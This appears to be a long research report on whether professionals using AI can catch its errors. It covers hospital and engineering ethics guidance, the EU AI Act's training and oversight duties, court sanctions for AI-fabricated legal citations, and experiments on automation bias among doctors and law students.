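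In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published recommendations for hospitals on using AI responsibly. They cover governance, privacy, data security, monitoring of AI tools after installation, confidential reporting of safety problems, checks for bias, and training suited to the tool and the staff member's role. The recommendations are voluntary, but hospitals take the Joint Commission seriously because its accreditation helps them qualify for Medicare payments. If it made the recommendations a condition of accreditation, hospitals could enforce the training through clinical privileges, as some already do for surgical robots. Federal rules require training in new types of mammogram, but no equivalent federal rule covers AI that helps read mammograms.

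### The engineer who sealed AI's plans

In Case 24-2, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered a detailed hypothetical about AI. An environmental engineer had two jobs for the same client. One was a report on a chemical that had become a concern as a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had monitored for more than a year. The other was a set of plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor the engineer had relied on to review drafts had just retired.

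The engineer used open-source AI software for both jobs. The software was new to the market, and the engineer had never used it before. For the report, the engineer entered the client's information, refined the request a few times and received a draft. The engineer checked the key facts against journal articles, used a search engine to make sure the wording did not copy anyone else's, and sealed the draft. For the plans, the engineer gave the AI's work only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site.

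The client was satisfied with the report, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The client told the engineer to fix the plans.

The board judged the report partly ethical and partly unethical. The engineer was competent in the subject and had reviewed the text thoroughly, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the engineer had uploaded the client's information without permission, which the board considered equivalent to making it public, and had left out necessary technical citations.

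The engineer failed more clearly on the plans. Using AI to draft them was not unethical in itself, but the engineer sealed them after a cursory look and so did not keep responsible charge. The board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, question the recommendations, understand the results, and accept them only once they meet professional standards.

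Comparing AI to an intern is sensible but incomplete. An engineer who has worked with an intern for a year knows which mistakes to expect, and can ask the intern why a valve is missing. This engineer did not know the software's weaknesses, and AI can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced the drawing. The missing safety features were also the kind of error that is hardest to spot by reading a drawing. To find them, the engineer would have had to go through the list of regulations and check the drawing for each required feature.

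The board's treatment of confidentiality depends on where the software ran, which the board did not explain. Open-source software can run entirely on an engineer's own computer, in which case the client's data would stay there. If the engineer used a public website that runs the software, the company behind the site might store the data. The factors in California's revised confidentiality note would distinguish these situations better than the label "open-source" does.

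The board's discussion and conclusion don't quite agree on disclosure. The board wrote in its discussion that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the code's requirement to give credit for engineering work. It concluded, however, that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and advised them to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The conclusion is the ruling, so disclosure is good practice rather than a duty. The conclusion is also more consistent with how engineers treat other tools, since they don't normally credit the software that analyzed a beam.

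The report might also fail a strict reading of NSPE's definition of responsible charge, since the engineer asked for a draft and then checked it. The board evidently thought that gathering the data, directing the software and checking the result were involvement enough. But it did not explain how much of a design an engineer can leave to AI before the engineer's check becomes the kind of late review that the definition excludes. This will be harder to judge as the software improves.

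The opinion is advisory, but the rules it is based on are binding in many places. The software rules in Florida and British Columbia, for example, cover AI as written. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 stating that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment.

Surveyors have gone further than engineers. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, a professional body based in London, published a mandatory standard for its members worldwide that took effect on March 9, 2026. When AI has a material effect on their work, members must understand the system's limits and record in writing whether they consider its output reliable. Unlike general responsibility for the result, this requirement would give a disciplinary panel a written record to inspect.

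### Europe puts the duty on employers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, affects professionals through their employers. Article 4 has applied since February 2, 2025. In its original wording, organizations that supply or use AI systems, including hospitals, law firms and engineering companies, must take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The measures should take account of what staff already know and how they will use the system.

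Article 4 requires training but sets no fixed hours, syllabus or test, and the Act sets no specific fine for breaching it. A small firm could perhaps comply with a short course and a record of who attended. The evidence on continuing education in medicine suggests that such a course would change practice only slightly. Article 4 still improves on Florida's three-hour requirement in one way, because employers are supposed to match the training to the tools their staff use.

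In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening the AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, governments and the Commission would have encouraged companies to promote AI literacy, and the companies would no longer have had a duty of their own. The EU's data protection authorities objected. Organizations planning training should check the Act's current consolidated text, since the original wording predates the package.

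The Act sets a stronger duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Under Article 14, the companies that build the systems must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Most professional rules require competence from the person who uses the tool, but the Act also requires that the tool be designed for competent oversight and that the employer give the overseer enough authority to act.

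The high-risk category covers only some professional work. It includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not ordinary research tools for lawyers. It also includes safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, and, as enacted in 2024, many medical devices that contain AI.

The Digital Omnibus has delayed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. They moved the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Until then, a European hospital has no obligation under Article 26 to appoint a trained overseer for a diagnostic system, though the doctor who relies on it is already responsible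 for the diagnosis.

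## Have sanctions reduced fabricated citations in court filings?

Fabricated citations are the clearest test so far of a competence duty for AI, because anyone with a good legal database can check whether a cited case exists. American judges have punished lawyers for them since June 2023, and the number of decisions about them has risen every year. The rise does not prove that sanctions have failed, because over the same period lawyers were using more AI, and judges and opponents were learning to spot fakes. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contains a fabricated citation.

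### *Mata v. Avianca*

The landmark case was a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. The plaintiff's lawyers had a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to help answer a motion to dismiss. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, records that their brief cited at least six cases that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the court and the other side challenged the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

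On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal trial court in Manhattan imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. He penalized them for more than the original mistake, finding bad faith in their "conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements after the problem came up.

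The case became famous, and the programmer Simon Willison predicted at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against doing the same. Willison (2025) later called that prediction naive. By June 2026, other courts had cited the decision 289 times, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Counts by year

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a list of court decisions worldwide that found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the list on October 12, 2026 and counted the American entries involving a lawyer.

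| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to about October 10 | 361 |

These figures are consistent with Vaquill's total and with an earlier count. They add to 586, and one undated entry would explain the difference from Vaquill's 587. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi put the number of American cases involving lawyers at 239 on February 18, 2026. Vaquill's figures give 225 by the end of 2025.

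At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465 entries, more than twice the 2025 figure. The final number will probably be higher, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database held 712 decisions from all countries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that it held 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. The other 939 dated from earlier years, so Charlotin added roughly a quarter of them after 2025 ended.

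Lawyers account for only about two-fifths of the American entries, and most of the others come from people representing themselves. Cronkite News (2025) published a breakdown in late October 2025, so we can compare how fast each group's total grew over the following year.

| Entries in the database | October 2025 | October 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, lawyers | 128 | 587 | 4.6 |
| US, people representing themselves | 189 | 885 | 4.7 |
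| Other countries, all parties | 162 | 692 | 4.3 |

This is a crude difference-in-differences comparison. American lawyers had bar opinions, technology courses and the risk of losing a license to make them careful. People representing themselves risked fines and dismissal, but they had no license to lose and probably read less legal news. If professional pressure had sharply reduced lawyers' errors, lawyers' entries should have grown more slowly than those of self-represented people, but the two grew at almost the same rate.

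This comparison is weak evidence, though. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other litigants, which would hide any improvement in how carefully they work. Charlotin's growing effort to collect cases also raises all three totals. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which adds cases to his, reports that the share of cases involving self-represented litigants has risen every year. That would be a faint sign that lawyers are doing better.

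### What the database leaves out

Each entry is a court decision, and some are only warnings. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as including a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money. Many entries are not about invented cases. Demir counts 933 worldwide in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that a lawyer who only checked that each case existed would miss.

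Many fabricated citations never reach the list. According to the UNC Law Library, it held about 720 American federal cases and 340 state ones in June 2026, although most American lawsuits are in state trial courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that opinions from those courts rarely reach Westlaw, one of the two main commercial databases. Charlotin told MPR News (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". A fake citation leaves no record if nobody notices it, or if a judge notices it and ignores it.

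The count can also rise without lawyers becoming less careful, for example because people use more AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterward. Markers of AI style appeared in 13.9% of later complaints not written on a standard form, after allowing for how often the markers flagged older complaints. Lawyers' use of AI may have grown at a different rate.

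Detection has improved too. Opposing lawyers have learned that a court may make the offender pay for the time they spent exposing a fake citation, which gives them a reason to look. Some judges have also begun to criticize opposing lawyers, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) reposted.

The database can gain more entries each year even as the share of briefs with fabricated citations falls. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1% of them contain a fabricated citation, and judges write about a fifth of those. The database gains 200 entries. The next year lawyers file 400,000 such briefs but check them better, so only 0.5% contain a fabricated citation. If judges still write about a fifth of those, the database gains 400 entries.

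### Who gets caught

Most of the lawyers in the database work alone or in small firms. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a Stanford analysis, examined 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

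Pfefferkorn describes a profession dominated by solo and small practices, so they would supply most of the cases even if they erred no more often than large firms. Their share of the cases therefore does not show that they are more careless. A fair comparison would need the number of briefs that firms of each size file. Larger firms also have more people who might catch a fake before it reaches the court.

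The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT featured in 18 of them and Westlaw's AI tools in six. In Vaquill's larger count, ChatGPT is also the most common of the named tools, and 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. Lawyers who buy a specialist tool still need to check its output, as the error rates of such tools also suggest. The disputes are ordinary ones, and contract cases (135) are the largest group among the entries involving American lawyers, followed by injury and other tort claims (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61).

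Lawyers give several explanations for fabricated citations. Many in Pfefferkorn's sample had not understood that AI could produce inaccurate results. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. A patent lawyer told a Kansas judge that his mother and aunt had been in the hospital and died shortly afterward (Weld 2026, *Atty Apologizes For ChatGPT-Hallucinated Citations In Briefs*). Others trusted someone else's work or the AI's. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and filed them without reading the result. Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

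An awareness duty can help only if lawyers file fabricated citations because they don't know that chatbots invent cases, and that explanation becomes less believable each year. A lawyer who knows that chatbots do this but has a midnight deadline needs more time or a colleague's help, which a course can't provide.

### Large firms and the Justice Department

Eleven of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had more than 25 lawyers, and two, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000. Butler Snow, which Alabama had hired to defend its prison system, filed two motions with nonexistent citations, according to *Three ChatGPT cases in May see US lawyers in hot water*. A partner had used ChatGPT without checking its output. In July 2025 the judge publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

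Large firms are more likely than solo lawyers to have AI policies, but a policy is not enough to prevent errors. One Giant Leap's *When AI writes the law* describes an American firm with strict rules on checking AI output, whose partners charge more than $2,000 an hour. The firm still had to apologize for a major court document in which opposing lawyers found several AI errors.

Government lawyers have made the same mistakes. In April 2026 a federal court in North Carolina publicly reprimanded a government lawyer who had filed an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and had not been candid about it. On November 17 the Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline. According to the ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026), the conduct included putting confidential documents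 into a public AI system and misleading a judge about how AI errors got into a filing.

### How penalties grew

In April 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York wrote that sanctions for fabricated citations tended to fall between $1,500 and $5,000. Courts have since imposed much larger ones. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, sanctions against two lawyers totaled $110,204.38, the largest amount for American lawyers in the database.

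Legal fees made up most of the Oregon total. The court charged $500 for each of 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of eight fabricated quotations, which makes $15,500. The remaining $94,704.38 was for fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. Awards like these depend on how much work the opponent had to do, so two lawyers who make the same mistake can pay very different amounts.

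Typical penalties have stayed small. Among the 158 American lawyer entries with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*. Enforcement is also uneven. The UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the majority of a federal appeals panel only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations and wanted sanctions.

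Courts have also started to suspend lawyers. The most influential order is *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), issued on June 3 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, had filed briefs with nonexistent cases and false quotations. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which summarizes 19 American orders, reports that unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's legal arguments and its lawyers did not check the citations. The court fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It also wrote that a competent lawyer must do more than check that cases are real and roughly relevant, and "must also read and reason" (quoted by the law firm Steptoe).

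Federal regulations require the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration courts, to suspend a lawyer immediately when it receives proof that a federal court has done so. Sethi argued that a duty to disclose AI use or verify citations would be enough protection. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the board rejected that argument and barred him for the same six months from practicing before the board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. It made the decision a precedent on October 1. Losing access to those bodies is a far heavier penalty for an immigration lawyer than a $2,500 fine.

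Ohio's Supreme Court went further on November 24, 2026, when it suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely. She had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. When the federal judge demanded copies, she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them, and she did not admit using AI until she was questioned at a hearing. But the complaint against her covered five client matters, and one couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The suspension is therefore a poor guide to the penalty an otherwise careful lawyer would face for citing four fake cases.

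### Punishment for the error and for lying about it

Most of the heaviest penalties punished dishonesty as well as the fabricated citations. Sethi and Rounds called their errors typographical, and one of them told the judges three times that AI "was not used" before conceding that it was possible. The court said the discipline was serious because of this lack of candor. In Colorado, Zachariah Crabill found the fake cases in his own motion before the hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. In November 2023 he was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

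A case in Ontario comes close to separating the punishment for fabricated citations from the punishment for lying about them. Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer with a clean 30-year record, filed a written argument containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. She told the judge that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge, apologized and promised to take at least six hours of courses. He accepted the apology. The severe punishment came only after she admitted that she had written the document herself. The disciplinary tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay $10,000, and she still faces contempt proceedings. *'Out of character'* (Mach, 2026) reports that the tribunal was "concerned" by her reckless reliance on AI but "extremely troubled" by her repeated lies.

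However, courts have also punished honest lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer promptly admitted that he had used a legal research tool. The appeals court credited his candor but still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to disciplinary authorities. In June 2026, a federal court in Mississippi barred two lawyers from appearing in the district for two years, mainly for "blindly relying on technology".

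Fines are less closely tied to a lawyer's candor than suspensions are. A Wyoming court fined a lawyer $3,000 after crediting his honesty. The Fifth Circuit fined another lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have fared better had she been more forthcoming. The number of fabricated citations and the court's habits seem to affect fines as much as candor does.

Lawyers reading these orders would learn mainly to confess quickly. That helps courts, but it does not teach lawyers to check each citation before filing. E-discovery enforcement had a similar weakness, because courts mostly punished bad faith and seldom punished incompetence alone.

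### Do sanctions deter?

Many judges have concluded that sanctions, or at least small ones, do not reduce fabricated citations. The Alabama judge who sanctioned Butler Snow's lawyers wrote that reprimands and modest fines had been insufficient, and in March 2026 the Sixth Circuit wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Some lawyers also reoffend. A Colorado federal court sanctioned one lawyer in 2025 for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations, and the same lawyer had to pay again in 2026 for misdescribing another case, although it is not certain that AI caused the second error.

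Judges see only the lawyers whom sanctions failed to deter, so their impression is weak evidence about the rest. Repeat offenders also look rare. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case. Four had two cases each, and the fifth, William Panichi, had four within 30 days, so he may have filed the later documents before the first ruling. But most of the cases were only months old, which left little time to reoffend.

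Sanctions may have made most lawyers careful, in which case Charlotin's database records the exceptions. It held about 720 American federal decisions from three years, including those about people without lawyers, while about 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues. The low count could mean that most lawyers are careful, but it could also mean that many fabricated citations go unnoticed.

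A rough calculation suggests that fines alone should deter very little. Suppose an unchecked AI-assisted brief has a 5% chance of containing a fabricated citation, and a judge notices and fines the lawyer in one of five such cases. With a median payment of $3,000, the expected fine for not checking is $30. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, worth more than $400 at a modest $250 an hour. The probabilities are guesses, but the conclusion holds unless they are far too low. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from conscience, publicity, the loss of clients and the fear of suspension. The Ninth Circuit's suspension is only six months old, too recent to show any effect on lawyers generally.

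One notorious case and a few fines did not end the problem. We can't tell from the record whether lawyers are learning slowly or not at all. Slow learning seems somewhat more likely, because a lawyer who reads about a suspension has an obvious reason to check citations. But lawyers' entries grew about as fast as everyone else's, which counts against a large effect from sanctions.

### How to find the real rate

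Researchers could measure the rate of fabricated citations by sampling briefs instead of rulings. Each year, they would draw a random sample of lawyers' briefs from electronic court records, check every citation against a full commercial database, and count the briefs that cite a nonexistent case. Briefs from before 2022 would show how often people made such errors without generative AI. Some errors did occur then, since Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation typos in appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021.

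If 0.5% of briefs contain a fabricated citation one year and 0.25% the next, researchers would need about 9,400 briefs from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Software could look up the citations first, leaving people to check only those it could not find.

This would give the rate for all briefs. To get the rate for AI-assisted ones, researchers would also need to know which lawyers had used AI. California's disclosure requirement, which starts in January 2027, could supply that, provided that lawyers comply and do not add the statement to every filing. The lawyer Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report all AI-related sanctions to the federal courts' administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). These reports would make the count of sanctions more complete but would not show how many AI-assisted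 briefs were accurate.

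## Can trained professionals reliably catch an AI assistant's errors?

Fabricated citations are among the easiest AI errors to catch, yet judges still find hundreds of them a year in lawyers' filings. Rules that leave responsibility with professionals assume that they can also catch harder errors, such as a cancer the software missed or a real case that does not support the argument. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving doctors advice that was sometimes wrong. The doctors caught some errors but accepted many others, and neither long experience nor a course in AI fully protected them.

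### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. A pilot with this bias may miss a fault because the warning system didn't flag it, or may follow the system's wrong instruction although other instruments contradict it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. Someone with too much to do watches the machine less closely, which is a sensible way to save effort as long as the machine is usually right.

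Better tools make the remaining errors harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, software that highlights suspicious spots reduces this effect when it is accurate, but when it is wrong, people rely on it too much and miss more cancers.

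Suppose a professional spends ten minutes checking each of 1,000 AI answers, or about 167 hours in total. If 20% of the answers are wrong and the checker catches 90% of the errors, that is a little under an hour of checking per error caught. If only 1% are wrong and the checker, now less alert, catches 70% of the errors, it is nearly 24 hours per error caught. The more accurate tool is still much safer, since three errors get through instead of twenty. But few busy people will keep checking for three working days to find one mistake.

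People may also learn to check AI output by running into its errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 for how much they verified, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey can't show which came first, because students who check more also find more fakes. But if running into errors does teach caution, people who use a more accurate tool will have fewer chances to learn it.

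Supervisors can also tell from a junior colleague's muddled memo that something is wrong, but AI can write as smoothly when it is mistaken as when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested the idea directly.

Professional responsibility probably helps people catch errors. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants showed less automation bias than the others. This is some of the best support for sign-off duties, although it comes from a laboratory task in which no one's license was at stake.

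### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

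| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how well the radiologists would have graded the images without one. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a useful product's would be. That should have made the radiologists suspicious, so they might miss rarer errors even more often.

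In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's public breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers (about ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) with the AI.

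The AI's false alarms did less harm. The set also included 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, and readers correctly cleared 39% of them with the AI, up from 21% without it. Readers seem to have been more willing to dismiss a mark than to doubt an unmarked image. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers therefore urged software companies to focus on reducing missed cancers. The exact figures would not hold in a clinic, because the study had only ten readers and so many AI mistakes among its cases.

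*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of making the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%).

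### Doctors who had trained in AI

If doctors accept bad advice because they don't understand AI, training should help. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, far more than Florida's three hours of technology courses for lawyers. The training included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the original recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

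Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on the three altered cases, the difference on those cases would be about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training prevented any errors, but the trained doctors still made many.

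A newer experiment suggests that checking sources may not be enough. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

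The physicians' judgment of the sources strongly predicted what they did when they and the AI disagreed.

| Physician's view of the sources | Wrong at first, then adopted the AI's correct answer | Right at first, then resisted the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

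These physicians had checked the evidence behind the answer, as a verification duty requires, and when it seemed to support a wrong answer, most gave up a correct one. The groups in the last column are small. Harder questions may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers did not randomly assign the physicians' views of the sources. Still, a source can appear to support an answer that is wrong for a particular patient.

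Error rates in such studies depend heavily on what researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in about 7% of cases, in an experiment where experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. The experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, but the 560 include those in which the AI's advice was right. Counted the same way, the rate for Chanda's physicians was about 3%. When the AI was wrong and those physicians had started out right, they abandoned their correct judgment 35% of the time. Time pressure did not make the tissue experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it made their errors larger.

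Computer readings of electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity, have been part of ordinary practice for decades, so they offer a comparison for AI assistants. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of traces that software had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and about 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. Catching three-quarters of the errors is useful but well short of reliable.

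### Law students' work with AI

Experiments in law have measured the quality of finished work more than the ability to catch planted errors. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomized trial, in which law students used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students gained most. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), an earlier experiment with law school exams, Choi and Schwarcz found that the best students did worse with the model.

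Newer tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 students six assignments to do with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources before it answers. Quality rose on four of the six assignments, by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. According to LawSites (2025), the gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism, and the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed.

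Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements, and work done with Vincent AI contained three. These are small numbers for a trial with several hundred assignments, but all of them were in work that students had handed in, so whatever checking the students did had not removed them.

In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 students wrote a legal memo in stages. Those who used AI to synthesize the source materials did that task 50% to 70% better than the others, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. At the end, everyone used AI to revise. Weaker drafts often improved, while some of the stronger ones got worse.

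The researchers suggest that AI replaced careful thinking in the strong drafts. That may be true, but chance could produce a similar pattern, because students whose first drafts score unusually well tend to score a little lower the next time, and students with poor first scores tend to rise. Every student revised with AI, so the trial had no comparison group that could separate the two explanations.

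### How often legal research tools are wrong

The best-known error rates come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, on more than 200 legal questions. The companies had advertised that their tools largely avoided hallucinations because they retrieved real legal documents before answering, but the study found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's answered 42%.

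An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Longer answers are therefore more likely to count as hallucinations. If each of ten statements has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of answers will contain at least one error. This is a reasonable way to count for lawyers, since one false statement about the law can lose a motion.

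The results describe products that have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Newer tools can still make errors. The court-appointed lawyer removed from *United States v. Farris* had prepared the faulty brief with CoCounsel, though one brief can't show how often the product fails.

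In a later test, in July 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions to ChatGPT, three legal AI products and lawyers working without generative AI. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that the four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81%. These scores include partial credit, so subtracting them from 100 does not give an error rate comparable with the earlier study's.

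In Vals AI's legal research benchmark, the AI products beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, particularly where the answer depended on context or judgment. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were absent. Companies could also withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer, so the results probably make the market look better than it is.

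Progress has not been steady either. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive versions of ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the earliest versions were fabricated. The share fell to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version but was 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

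### Alerts that doctors ignore

Prescribing software has long warned doctors too often. It shows an alert when a drug may interact with another, duplicate one the patient already takes, or harm someone with an allergy or weak kidneys. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

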